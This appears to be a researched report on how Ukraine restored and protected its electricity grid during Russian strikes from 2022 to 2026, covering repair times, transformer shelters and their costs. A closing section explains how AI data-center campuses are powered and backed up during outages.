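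Damage to the grid made the frequency drop. Emergency protection then disconnected the Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytskyi nuclear plants, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Power supply to ZNPP restored* (2022) reported, citing the state nuclear company Energoatom. Without their 7.7 gigawatts, more than half of what Ukraine had available at the end of that year, the rest of the system was far short of supply. The network broke apart, the link to the European grid failed, and every region had blackouts. The occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which was not supplying Ukraine at the time, lost its outside power. NV's *First reactor at Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant re-connected to grid* (2022) reported that about 469,000 customers in the Khmelnytskyi region, almost 80% of the total there, lost power.

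Operators recover from such a failure with a black start. They begin with plants that need little or no outside power to start, use those to energize nearby lines, and then connect larger plants and groups of users in small steps to keep supply and demand matched. Separate sections can be joined only once their generators turn in step. The Congressional Research Service notes that the industry considers a black start one of the most complex operations on a grid.

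Ukrenergo brought hydroelectric and thermal plants back first and nuclear plants later, according to Babel. This is the usual order, because a hydroelectric plant can start within minutes, while a nuclear plant needs a stable outside supply for its own pumps and then many hours to reach full power. Ukrenergo said the recovery took longer than after earlier attacks because the nuclear plants had gone offline.

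In a briefing published by Media Center Ukraine, Oleksandr Kharchenko of the Energy Research Centre said the grid was whole again within 10 to 11 hours. AFP's *Ukraine nuclear plants reconnect to grid after strikes* (2022) reported that workers had reconnected the three nuclear plants by the morning of November 24. The plants could then draw power from the grid but were not yet supplying any. The ministry expected them to start supplying power by the evening, and the first reactor at Khmelnytskyi did return that day. The Zaporizhzhia plant regained outside power a day after losing it, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In 2025 it waited a month, when the fault was in its own lines near the front.

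Among users, water, heating and drainage utilities got power back first, also through backup routes, according to Interfax's *Ukrainian power system gradually recovering after 'emergency shutdowns'*. Most households had to wait. When Kharchenko spoke, the main parts of the grid were working more or less normally, but the system had only about 70% of the power it needed to supply everyone.

The network was whole again in less than half a day, but the power shortage lasted longer, and full nuclear output took about three weeks to return. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who then headed Ukrenergo, said that all regions had supply again and that the nuclear plants would be back at their planned output in one or two days. He hoped to replace emergency outages with scheduled ones then. But one South Ukraine unit only reconnected on November 30 and needed another 29 hours to reach full output, according to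 Interfax's *South Ukraine NPP connects generating unit to grid* (2022). Ukrinform's *One more nuclear power unit connected to Ukraine’s energy system* (2022) reported that the last of the nine units returned on December 13, after repairs.

Most of these times come from Ukrainian officials, who had good reasons to sound confident. But the return of the nuclear units is hard to fake, because IAEA inspectors monitor the plants closely. The 10 to 11 hours also fit the ministry's account that the grid was operating as a single system by the next morning.

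In April 2023 Kudrytskyi told the US trade publication Utility Dive that Ukrenergo had responded to the failure by developing a procedure to keep the grid in balance and stop it from collapsing. By then the system had stayed stable through eight or nine further attacks. He declined to explain the method. Kevin Perry, formerly of the US grid operator Southwest Power Pool, suspected that Ukraine was deliberately splitting the grid into islands, each with enough generation for its own users, so that a failure in one could not bring down the others.

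Whatever the procedure was, it did not prevent all later failures. Ukraine and Moldova separated from the European network in the outage of January 31, 2026.

### What made repairs fast

Much of the speed came from decisions that Ukraine, or the Soviet Union, made before the missile strikes began. Ukraine's grid once served a large part of Soviet heavy industry, and officials say that every city could receive power by several routes. In Euromaidan Press' *Why does Ukraine’s grid survive missiles that would black out Europe?* (2025), Kudrytskyi, who had by then left Ukrenergo, also credits this excess capacity for the grid's survival. The Congressional Research Service says the claim conflicts with the IEA's finding that transmission lines could not carry the full output of some nuclear plants. Both can be true, because a city may have several routes for a load that has shrunk since Soviet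 times, while one large plant lacks lines for all of its output.

Ukrenergo had also stockpiled spare equipment and built reserve control centers before the invasion. It had modeled how the grid would work at different levels of destruction, so its operators had thought through many of the situations they later faced. Crews added to the spares by stripping damaged equipment for parts.

The workforce mattered at least as much. Jermalavičius and colleagues report that Ukrainian energy companies kept full-time repair units and expanded them quickly after the invasion. Ukrenergo called its thousands of specialists the decisive factor in fast repairs. A company that relied on contractors would have had to compete for them with every other damaged site in the country. Ukraine exempted some energy workers from military service, though the army could still call up others. Regional distribution companies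 sent each other crews and equipment, and the government simplified procedures for connecting new equipment.

Foreign donors supplied transformers, other equipment and tools, much of it second-hand and in mixed batches. Ukrainian engineers had to adapt it to a grid with different technical characteristics. DiXi Group concludes from this that standard parts sped up repairs more than money did. One warehouse can serve many substations if they share a few types of transformer, switch and control system, whereas each repair to a unique substation needs its own design, purchase and tests.

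Lower demand also helped, because a grid that has to supply less power can tolerate more damage. In 2023 the EU paid for a program that let households exchange five old light bulbs for five LED bulbs. The EU's delegation in Ukraine predicted that this would cut peak demand by about one gigawatt. If so, the program narrowed the gap between supply and demand nearly half as much as a year of rebuilding thermal plants did later.

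Russia also attacked the means of repair. The Congressional Research Service reports strikes on Ukrainian factories that made equipment for the old Soviet-era grid and on the specially adapted transformers that linked Ukraine's network to its European neighbors.

Ukraine has begun to replace some large plants with many small ones instead of rebuilding them. By February 2026 it had small gas-fired and cogeneration units in almost every region, with a total capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, based on the ministry's regional figures as reproduced by DiXi Group. An attacker would have to find and hit hundreds of sites to remove that much capacity. The units are meant to supply nearby water utilities, hospitals, heating and industry, so they also reduce the load on damaged lines.

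### Waiting for a new transformer

Even a crew that can install a transformer in four days has to wait if no replacement is available. DiXi Group wrote in 2026 that autotransformers can take months to produce and that ready-made units are scarce. The World Bank listed large autotransformers among the Ukrainian grid's most urgent needs and warned that they are hard to find and to move quickly because their specifications differ from country to country.

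More exact figures for waiting times are older and cover smaller transformers. According to the Congressional Research Service, US power executives said in December 2022 that a new distribution transformer took more than a year to arrive, up from three months in 2020, and that average costs had doubled or tripled. Distribution transformers are much simpler than the large ones on the transmission grid, so large ones were unlikely to arrive sooner. The head of Ukrenergo said of the worldwide search for large transformers that it was obvious no one was ready.

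Replacing a destroyed transformer can therefore take four days or a year or more, depending on whether a spare exists. So repair times can get longer during a campaign even if the crews get better, because each strike may use up a spare that nobody can replace before the next one. Ukraine lost about 350 pieces of equipment beyond repair in September and October 2026, or roughly six a day. Most were probably not large transformers, but no prewar stock could cover losses at that rate for long without new deliveries.

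### Imports from Europe

Power from abroad can replace lost generation at once if the lines can carry it. Ukraine's permitted trade with the European grid began at 100 megawatts in mid-2022. Ukraine first used the link to export electricity, until Russia's attacks stopped the exports in October 2022. Small imports began in January 2023, and by February the import limit had reached 700 megawatts, about the output of one coal-fired power plant. In January 2026 the limit rose from 2,150 to 2,450 megawatts, according to DiXi Group.

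The limit covers Ukraine and Moldova together and is lower than what the cross-border lines could physically carry. European grid operators calculate it under the N-1 rule, subtract a margin of 250 megawatts for power that flows along unplanned routes, and reset it every month. If a strike damages one of the few substations where imports enter Ukraine, the limit can fall just when the country needs more power.

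Even at 2,450 megawatts, imports could cover only about 15% of the 16.4 gigawatts of peak demand that Ukraine expected on February 12, 2026. Imported power must also cross the country from west to east. In December 2025 all nine nuclear units under Ukrainian control were running and Ukraine was importing electricity, but the main difficulty had become moving power between the central and eastern parts of the grid, according to the Ministry of Energy's *Ukraine Working to Stabilize Power Grid After Massive Russian Attacks* (2025). Russia had just struck important nodes there, so more imports would not have helped users in the east.

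Imports help some users more than others. In early December 2026, energy minister Shmyhal ordered work on rules that would give businesses more ways to buy imported electricity during shortages. Under such rules, a company may keep running while others wait their turn for power, if it can pay for imports and damaged lines don't cut it off from them.

### When strikes outpace repairs

Jermalavičius and colleagues attribute the grid's survival partly to Ukraine repairing damage faster than Russia caused it. If, for example, strikes disable two substations a week and each takes two weeks to repair, four will be out of service on average. If repairs take eight weeks because spares have run out, the average rises to sixteen, even with no increase in attacks. If crews can finish only one substation a week, the backlog grows by one every week.

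Lasting loss therefore depends on how often strikes recur compared with how long repairs take. By DiXi Group's count, mass attacks on energy came about once a month up to September 2024 and about every 13 days over the next 17 months. These are averages, and because the attacks came in clusters, the actual gaps were often much shorter or longer. Switching or installing a spare transformer takes much less time than either interval. A three-week repair can be finished within a month but not within 13 days. Rebuilding a power plant takes longer than either interval, so an attacker can keep a plant out of service with a strike every few months.

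Destruction outpaced repair at the thermal plants after May 2025. Their available capacity had risen to 4.7 gigawatts that month, but fell to 2.5 in October and 1.8 in January 2026. Ukraine lost 2.9 gigawatts of thermal capacity in eight months, about twice as fast as it had regained it in the year before. Hydroelectric capacity, which had stayed between 3.4 and 3.9 gigawatts for a year, fell to 2.0 by October.

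Nominal nuclear capacity did not change, but the damaged grid could use less of it. DiXi Group found 12 mentions of reduced output at nuclear plants in the IAEA's reports for 2025, compared with three each in 2023 and 2024. Counting mentions is a crude measure, but more attentive reporting alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

### Kyiv's winter of 2025–2026

Kyiv is the best-documented place where repairs fell behind. Russia struck the city's power plants and the large substations around it that bring in power from the rest of the country. With its own plants damaged, the city needed more power from outside, but the damaged substations could deliver less of it. On the morning after the attack of January 9, 2026, more than 500,000 consumers had no electricity, and different parts of the city had scheduled or emergency outages.

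DiXi Group estimates that Kyiv's power deficit in January and February was 35–45% of available winter generation capacity. The wording is ambiguous, and the city could cover about 70% of its demand if the percentage refers to the power available to the city, but only 55–65% if it refers to demand. In both cases the operator had to disconnect a large share of users at any given hour, so most households lost power for part of every day.

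Repair fell behind in large part because Russia kept striking facilities it had already damaged, which DiXi Group says left less time for recovery and made the damage cumulative. On February 3, Russia struck plants that supply both heat and electricity in several major cities. Kyiv's three large plants of this kind together make up 47% of the city's installed heating capacity. Damage to one of them, the Darnytsia plant, left many buildings without central heating.

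To prepare for outages, the city's heating company had installed 136 backup generators, 15 small units that produce both heat and power, and 69 mobile boilers before the winter. According to DiXi Group, these kept the heating system broadly functional but could not make up for direct strikes on the three large plants. Backup equipment for a boiler house can power its pumps but can't replace the heat from a plant that serves whole districts.

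Officials kept power on for the metro, which carried 71% of the passengers on the city's electric transport. They cut power to trams and trolleybuses and replaced them with diesel buses. Only one in four or five public fast chargers for electric cars worked during emergency outages. Food shops ran on small diesel generators, many of which were built to run for 8 to 12 hours at a time but had to run around the clock in freezing weather.

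Factories were already a low priority for electricity in the first winter, when major industrial companies with intact production lines had to cut output for lack of power, according to the Congressional Research Service. A large industrial user without its own generators can therefore lose power for long periods, even if its own connection is undamaged, because the grid operator needs the electricity for other users.

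Even the metro, which had priority for power, stopped along with everything else when the grid failed on January 31. Priority determines who gets the power that remains, but it can't protect anyone from a failure of the whole network.

Cold weather also limited what repairs could achieve. In some buildings, water froze in pipes that nobody had drained in time, and the pipes burst. Restoring electricity did not bring back the heating there until the pipes were replaced, and much of that work had to wait until temperatures rose above freezing. DiXi Group concludes that beyond a certain point such damage builds up faster than crews can repair it, but notes that nobody has officially confirmed how many buildings were affected.

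By that winter there was less to switch to, more of the damage was in plants that take many months to rebuild, and the next attack usually came before repairs from the last one were complete. These problems, rather than slow crews, probably caused the overall deficit. Some repairs in Kyiv and elsewhere were quicker than anything Ukrainian companies had managed in peacetime.

### Repairs under fire, autumn and December 2026

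In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine restored power to more users than ever before but still had longer outages. Shmyhal said energy workers had reconnected almost 15 million consumers in November, the Ukrainian news site DSnews (2026) reported. Of these, DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million families in Kyiv and four regions, its highest monthly figure of the war, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Рекорд від початку війни* (2026).

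These totals must count many households several times, since a family that loses power in three attacks and gets it back each time adds three reconnections. A record number of reconnections therefore shows that crews worked fast and that Russia kept cutting the power again. It doesn't show that the grid was recovering.

The figures allow a rough estimate of the average repair time. Fifteen million reconnections in a month are about 500,000 a day. In mid-November, almost 700,000 families across the country had no power, by President Zelenskyy's count, which Mukhina cites. If that was a typical day, the average user waited about a day and a half. This estimate is weak because it relies on one day's count, and waits probably varied widely, with many users reconnected within hours and others, like those around Kyiv, after four days.

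By late November, the worst-hit areas were being struck again before a four-day repair could be finished. Ukrainian authorities had counted more than 100 strikes since September in each of four regions, including Kyiv's, ABC News reported on November 21. That is more than one a day in each region, or about five every four days. Not all the strikes hit the same sites, but the repairs needed the same crews and spare parts. Hourly outage schedules were in force in most of the country. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage.

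Russian strikes on repair crews also slowed repairs. Shmyhal accused Russia of deliberately hitting crews with second attacks while they worked at damaged sites. DSnews reported that Russian attacks killed three energy workers and wounded ten in a single day at the start of December. Intent is hard to prove from outside, since any second strike on a damaged substation is likely to hit a crew, but the effect on repair times is the same either way. Crews must take cover during alerts and may have to wait before entering a site, and skilled workers are harder to replace than most equipment.

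By December 5, the Dnipropetrovsk region was returning from a large blackout to scheduled outages, Ukrinform reported. Russian attacks had left some consumers in six regions without power that morning and had wounded more energy workers, according to the news site Regionews. Crews were still restoring supply within days, but in many places they could only restore it with scheduled outages.

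## Shelters for transformers and substations

Replacing a destroyed large transformer can take a year or more if Ukraine has no spare. Air defense never stops every drone, so since 2023 Ukrainian builders have been putting concrete shelters around the transformers most important to the grid. According to DiXi Group, air defense makes damage less likely and less widespread, while shelters limit the consequences of the strikes that get through.

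### The three levels and who built them

*How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor, gives the definitions that the authorities adopted in the summer of 2023:

- Level 1 consists of sandbags and similar barriers that stop fragments.
- Level 2 is a concrete structure around a transformer, meant to withstand direct hits by attack drones.
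- Level 3 is a much larger permanent structure, meant to withstand direct hits by individual missiles.

*Ukraine's Energy Sector in March 2026* (2026), a review by the Kyiv think tank Razumkov Centre, adds that level 2 should withstand the blast of missiles that explode nearby. By January 2026 Ukraine had nine types and levels of protection for critical infrastructure of all kinds, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*, but officials still mostly speak of three.

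A substation can cover several dozen hectares, which is too much to put under concrete. Planners therefore reserved protection levels 2 and 3 for the large autotransformers and left much of the other equipment in the open.

The government ordered standard shelter designs and a list of the most important substations in December 2022, two months after the mass attacks began. The following summer it made Ukrenergo responsible for shelters at 63 substations and the Restoration Agency, a state body that also builds roads and housing, responsible for those at 22. Ukrenergo raised about €312 million for shelters from foreign lenders and donors. The Agency looked for donors for two years without success and relied on the state budget.

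Builders cannot safely work around a live high-voltage transformer, so Ukrenergo had to switch off equipment at each site. This could leave consumers without power, and it reduced the capacity of a grid that Russia was attacking. Ukrenergo therefore built the shelters in two phases, starting with the substations that carry power across the country, according to hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo completes 1st stage of passive protection for critical equipment* (2025) reported that the company had finished the first phase by September 2025 and planned to finish the second in the first quarter of 2026. A month later, the company was aiming for the first half of 2026.

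Ukrenergo was also delayed because it had to revise its designs when the military supplied new data, and it agreed on a full list of requirements with the emergency service only in August 2024. State auditors found that even the Restoration Agency's drone shelters were less than 75% ready at the end of 2024, and the Agency had awarded the work without open bidding (Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025)). Oleksandr Kharchenko of the Energy Research Centre also blames the delays on complacency after a winter with few power cuts.

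### How many transformers have shelters

Business Censor published the most detailed count, which comes from a parliamentary commission that investigated the energy sector. In October 2025, 69 autotransformers were in service inside level 2 shelters, 44 of them at Ukrenergo's building sites and 25 at the Agency's. The 69 include one that Russia later destroyed. Another five were in shelters but not yet connected, and builders were still working on shelters for 45 more. The program therefore covered 119 autotransformers, 74 of which were already in shelters.

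Most of the competing claims from that autumn fit these numbers. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, said in November that more than 70 of its 160 to 180 large transformers had shelters (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity*, 2025). If he meant the same 74, they make up 41–46% of the total. His successor, Vitalii Zaichenko, said in October that over half of the company's transformers could withstand drone strikes (Interfax-Ukraine, *More than 50% of Ukrenergo transformers protected enough to withstand Shahed drone*, 2025). He may have been counting only the 119 transformers in the program, in which case the 74 make up 62%.

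In January 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, went further and said that "virtually all substations" had protection, as RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) reported. But most substations have two or three large transformers, and a substation can count as protected when only one of them has a shelter. Two months later Shmyhal told parliament that work on level 2 protection was continuing at 84 substations and 134 other critical elements. He said the work was 80% complete for Ukrenergo and 95% complete for the Agency, according to Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites*.

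The figures for late 2026 are harder to reconcile. Shmyhal said on October 30 that 235 transformers had level 2 protection, according to h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026). Ukrenergo doesn't have that many large transformers, so the number must include smaller ones or other companies' equipment. A few days later, Ukrinform quoted him as referring to 235 protective structures, a broader category. The Agency for Restoration's *Digest* (2026) lists 133 protective elements at 109 facilities in the second phase alone of its program, which also covers heating, water and transport.

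A week after that, Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said that only a third of Ukrenergo's large transformers had concrete shelters, according to Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). He had visited substations and accused officials of giving the government an overly optimistic account. With two or three transformers at each of 84 substations, a third would be between 56 and 84. The commission's figure of 74 from a year earlier is within that range, so either Nahorniak was using an old figure or Ukrenergo had finished few new shelters since. The company had planned to complete the remaining shelters by the summer, so finishing only a few would mean a serious delay.

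Sheltering only some transformers may still protect much of the power supply, because the grid has excess capacity from Soviet times. Consumption was about 300 billion kilowatt-hours in 1991 and is now under 100 billion. Kudrytskyi estimates that Ukrenergo's transformers can carry two to three times what the country uses. At that ratio, 70 of 170 transformers could carry between 80% and 125% of consumption. He concludes that the sheltered ones could meet all or nearly all demand, even in winter. But this national estimate doesn't account for damaged lines between regions, and a sheltered transformer can't carry power unless the equipment around it works.

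### What 98% effectiveness means

The best-known claim about the shelters is that level 2 is 98% effective. Kharchenko made it in November 2025, based on the commission's data, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). According to the data, by October 15 Russia had destroyed one autotransformer among 74 protected facilities, with a direct hit by a heavy missile. The more precise figure is 98.6%, which the same organization had rounded to 99% earlier in November in *Second-level protection for energy facilities is 99% effective* (2025).

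This is a survival rate for transformers. It doesn't show that a shelter defeats 98 or 99 of every 100 hits, because nobody has published the number of hits on sheltered transformers. If there had been 20 hits, one loss would mean that 5% succeeded, and if there had been 500, only 0.2%. Shelters that Russia never attacked also count as successes, as do those that were only a few weeks old and the five whose transformers were not yet in service.

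Other statements suggest a rough upper limit of about 4% on the share of hits that destroyed a sheltered transformer. In late 2025 Serhii Sukhomlyn, then head of the Agency, said that shelters had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations, and Kharchenko described one facility that took 13 hits in a single attack and kept working. Even if that facility was among those Sukhomlyn counted and the others were hit only once each, there were at least 28 hits, including the one that destroyed a transformer. The true share was probably much lower, since Kharchenko said that several substations had taken 13 to 15 direct hits, and Shmyhal said in January 2026 that some shelters had survived up to 20 drones. All of these statements come from people who wanted the program to continue, and some of the "hits" may have been near misses.

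The commission found that Russia destroyed several unsheltered transformers in the second half of 2024 at sites where level 2 protection was unfinished. These losses suggest that the shelters made a real difference, though Russia may have picked the sites that were still open. Kudrytskyi made a much more modest claim earlier, while he still ran Ukrenergo. He said that protection had saved at least half of the objects in one series of attacks (Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection*), but many of those objects probably had only lighter or unfinished protection.

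According to Shmyhal's newest figure, a ballistic missile hit a sheltered object only once in the six months to the autumn of 2026. Ukraine was intercepting very few ballistic missiles by then, so air defense can't explain much of this. Russia was probably aiming at other targets, so the figure is little evidence of how strong the shelters are. Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, doubts that they would withstand systematic attacks, according to NV's *Russia aims to cut consumers off from nuclear plants by striking substations* (2026). Shelters also suffer damage, as Shmyhal acknowledged in March, so they need ongoing repairs.

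### What the shelters cost

Ukrenergo had spent about $300 million on concrete shelters by the end of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Including the Agency's spending, the total for transmission substations was over 40 billion hryvnias, about $950 million at the late-2025 exchange rate. The Agency thus spent about twice as much as Ukrenergo, although it was responsible for about a third as many substations.

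| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 shelter for one transformer, Ukrenergo | About $3 million on average | Business Censor |
| Level 2 shelter for one transformer, Restoration Agency | About $5–12 million | Business Censor |
| Level 2 shelter at a small substation, 2025 contracts | About $1.5 million | Business Censor |
| Level 3 structure for one substation (contract value) | Over $100 million | Business Censor |
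| One underground substation | Tens of millions of dollars | Kyiv Independent |
| One Patriot interceptor missile | About $3 million (Shmyhal's figure) | RBC-Ukraine |

Komersant Ukrainian (2025) reports that drones disabled a transformer priced at about $7 million at a substation in the autumn of 2025. Work on a concrete shelter there had started two years earlier, but the site still had only level 1 protection. A $3 million shelter pays for itself in equipment alone if it reduces the chance of losing such a transformer during its lifetime by a little over 40 percentage points. At the upper end of the Agency's prices, the shelter costs more than the transformer inside, but it can still be worthwhile if it spares many people a long wait for power.

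The commission concluded that the Agency had paid three to four times the market price, and its chairman called for the police to investigate the contracts. The Agency later renegotiated them and said it had saved 8 billion hryvnias.

Shmyhal told parliament that a level 2 shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, and that stopping a ballistic missile takes two or three Patriots. This comparison favors shelters too much, because level 2 shelters are not designed to survive a direct missile hit. An interceptor also protects whatever the incoming missile was going to hit, including people. But each interceptor works only once, while some shelters have survived many attacks. Ukraine had few interceptors left in the autumn of 2026, so the main advantage of shelters may be that Ukraine can build them itself.

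### The dispute over level 3

In 2023 the Agency signed contracts for level 3 structures at all 22 of its substations, worth 98 billion hryvnias in total, five times the value of its level 2 contracts. In UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times*, Sukhomlyn said each would be an enormous building beside an existing substation, with a new substation installed inside. The case for them was that only level 3 was meant to survive a direct missile hit, and Russia had plenty of missiles.

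Foreign donors refused to pay for so many buildings of an untested type, and work at most sites stopped in summer 2024. Shmyhal, then prime minister, said that September that Ukraine would mothball most of them and continue with one or two. By October 2025 none was complete, and the commission saw no justification for finishing them. Sukhomlyn said they were between 10% and 56% built and blamed unstable funding. According to Sereda in *Ukraine has not concluded any new agreements to protect its energy sector*, the Agency signed no new level 3 contracts in 2025 or 2026. By July 2026 it had published no newer figures on the shelters' progress.

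By late November 2025 the Agency had spent 28 billion hryvnias on protecting substations, at least 16 billion of it on level 3. At Ukrenergo's average price, that 16 billion would have paid for about 130 level 2 shelters, more than enough for the roughly 90 to 110 large Ukrenergo transformers that still lacked one. Ukraine might not have finished them all in time, because equipment has to be switched off during construction however much money is available. But the unfinished level 3 buildings protected nothing during the worst winter of the war, while cheaper shelters were surviving drone strikes.

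### Moving substations underground

Ukrenergo once considered underground substations impractical. A company representative explained in Online.ua's *Is it possible to build underground electrical substations in Ukraine* that they would cost several times as much as ordinary ones and need special equipment, and that countries such as Japan build them mainly because they lack space. But by February 2026, Zaichenko said, the company had secured one substation in an underground bunker and was working on another.

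He also said that Ukraine could not afford to do the same for all of Ukrenergo's nearly 100 key substations. The work would cost tens of millions of dollars per substation, or at least a couple of billion in total, and Ukrenergo had to restructure its debt before it could ask the European Investment Bank for a loan. Kharchenko expects the work to take years.

Some of what officials call underground substations may have only part of their equipment underground. Nahorniak says Ukrenergo has three underground buildings, which house control equipment rather than transformers. He thinks they work well and that all 84 substations should have one.

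The regional power company in Zaporizhzhia is building two underground substations for the distribution grid. In late July, local officials said the work was nearly finished and that they planned to complete it in October, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). DSnews reported that builders were still at work at the end of October and that the region had spent almost 4 billion hryvnias on protection of all kinds in a year and a half.

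### How Russia responded

Russia first tried to break through the shelters. In the autumn of 2025 Oleksii Kuleba, the minister responsible for the Agency, said that Russian drones carried warheads twice as heavy as two years earlier and that Russia was hitting the same target 15 or even 20 times. Judging by the few known losses, this did not work well, and it used up drones that Russia could have sent elsewhere.

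By late 2026 Russia was increasingly attacking what had no shelter. Nahorniak says it no longer tries to break the concrete and instead targets transformers that still stand in the open. Ivan Yuryk of Ukrenergo's management board said in November, according to DSnews, that at substations where the transformers are well protected, Russia now tries to damage as much of the surrounding equipment as possible. He said crews can repair much of the damage from an ordinary strike in two or three hours if no second strike follows, and the new tactic is meant to make repairs take longer. A year earlier, Zaichenko had said that Ukrenergo was beginning to shelter some of this other important equipment. Russia also attacked power lines, which nobody can fully shelter, as Kurylenko points out in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* (2026).

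The other gap was the distribution grid, which had very few shelters for its more than 3,000 smaller transformers. Mapped strikes on this grid rose sharply in the winter of 2025–2026. The regional companies that own most of these transformers get their income from tariffs set by a regulator, which include no money for shelters. Kharchenko says that a director who built one anyway could go to prison. The smaller transformers are easier to replace than Ukrenergo's, but most of these companies have few spares.

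In October 2025 the government set aside 6 billion hryvnias for shelters at over 100 regional sites and 15 railway substations, and by late November officials had proposed shelters for more than 350 other facilities. By July 2026 the Agency had completed the main work at 110 sites. At the price of the 2025 contracts, shelters for 3,000 small transformers would cost about 180 billion hryvnias, more than four times what Ukraine had spent on its transmission substations by then. An attacker with enough drones can therefore keep finding unprotected targets, although each one is worth much less than a large transformer.

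The shelters probably caused only part of this shift. With its larger supply of drones, Russia might have attacked smaller sites anyway. Without the shelters, it is harder to explain why Russia turned to other equipment inside sheltered substations, since the transformers would otherwise have been the most valuable targets there.

### What the shelters bought

Shmyhal says the shelters, together with about 20,000 repair workers and stocks of equipment, allow Ukraine to restore energy sites in days instead of months. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for substations. If the large transformer survives, crews can often repair the surrounding equipment or replace it from stock.

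The shelters did not prevent long outages, partly because they did little for power plants, whose losses caused much of the shortage in the winter of 2025–2026. Sukhomlyn estimated that covering one large thermal plant would take about five years and tens of billions of hryvnias. Plants also need transformers to send out their power, and at many plants these stood in the open. Kudrytskyi told Euromaidan Press about a plant in eastern Ukraine whose machine hall was undamaged but cut off from the grid because drones had destroyed the transformers outside. Work on protection at the nuclear plants began only in late 2024, and anti-corruption investigators later released recordings of people discussing kickbacks on the contracts.

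Ukraine went through the first winter of attacks without any concrete shelters, and three years later many transformers still lacked one. Where shelters were finished, they saved equipment that Ukraine could not quickly replace and made Russia use more weapons to do less lasting damage. In November 2026, Yuryk said that Ukraine faced long waits for high-voltage equipment and had too few contractors to build shelters and repair damaged sites.

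## How AI campuses are powered and what they do in an outage

A large AI campus usually has its own substation, with the same kind of transformers that Ukraine has been sheltering under concrete. Cloud data centers have long kept enough batteries and diesel generators to keep running when grid power fails. AI campuses vary more. Some have full backup, some have less, and a few generate all their own electricity.

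### From the grid connection to the chips

The campus substation lowers the voltage of power from the transmission grid. Cables carry the power to the buildings, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a set of batteries with fast electronics, sits between these transformers and the servers. If the voltage sags or disappears, the UPS takes over at once.

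Backup power designs vary widely, according to *Incident Review*, a study by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the US grid. Some operators install large battery units that carry 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the server racks. Rotary systems use the momentum of a heavy flywheel to drive a generator until a diesel engine starts. A campus that drew 500 megawatts would need 100 to 250 of the large battery units to cover its whole load.

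UPS batteries only have to supply power through a short disturbance or until the backup generators start. Supplying 500 megawatts for ten minutes takes about 83 megawatt-hours of stored energy, while a full day takes 12,000. Some newer campuses plan much larger batteries. At one, the batteries could supply almost the full output of its 350-megawatt gas plant for two hours, although developers install such batteries mainly to smooth swings in demand.

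Diesel generators can run much longer, but supplying 500 megawatts would take about 3 million liters of fuel a day, or 100 big tanker trucks, since a large generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. With generators of 2 to 3 megawatts each, the campus would need about 170 to 250 machines, plus any spares. Data centers commonly store enough fuel for a day or two and depend on deliveries after that.

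Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling must run whenever they do. The research group Epoch AI counts a campus's power use in layers: the AI chips, then whole servers, then all the computing equipment, and finally the entire site, including cooling, lighting and losses. Backup power that covers only the computing equipment is of little use, because the servers would soon overheat and shut down.

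| Stage | What it can carry | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and campus substation | The whole campus | As long as the grid supplies it |
| UPS batteries or flywheels | Servers, sometimes also cooling | Seconds to minutes |
| Large on-site batteries | Part or nearly all of the campus | Up to a few hours |
| Diesel generators | Part or all of the campus | A day or two on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
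| On-site gas plant | Part or all of the campus | As long as gas arrives and enough machines work |

Engineers usually add one or two spare machines at each stage so that a single failure doesn't stop the site. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) explains that a fully fault-tolerant data center duplicates everything, including power, cooling and the AI hardware itself. This costs far more than adding spares, since duplicating the AI chips would double the cost of the most expensive part of the campus. Few owners would pay that for a training run that can wait.

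### Grid power, on-site gas or a neighboring plant

Most planned campuses would still rely on the grid in normal operation and keep batteries and generators for emergencies. About two-thirds of the data centers over 100 megawatts proposed in 2025 would use grid power alone, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The others would generate some or all of their power on site.

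Counting projects understates the role of on-site power, because the largest proposed data centers would run without the grid. Five off-grid proposals from 2025, each of at least 4.5 gigawatts, made up 30.5 of the 181 gigawatts proposed that year, or 17%. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 were also fully off-grid, while combinations of grid and on-site power became more common. However, the institute expects data centers to eventually use only a quarter of the power that developers have planned since 2021.

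Developers build their own power plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In parts of Virginia, that can take up to seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the data firm Cleanview. A gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $10–12 billion a year, so even an inefficient plant can pay for itself if it lets the campus open early.

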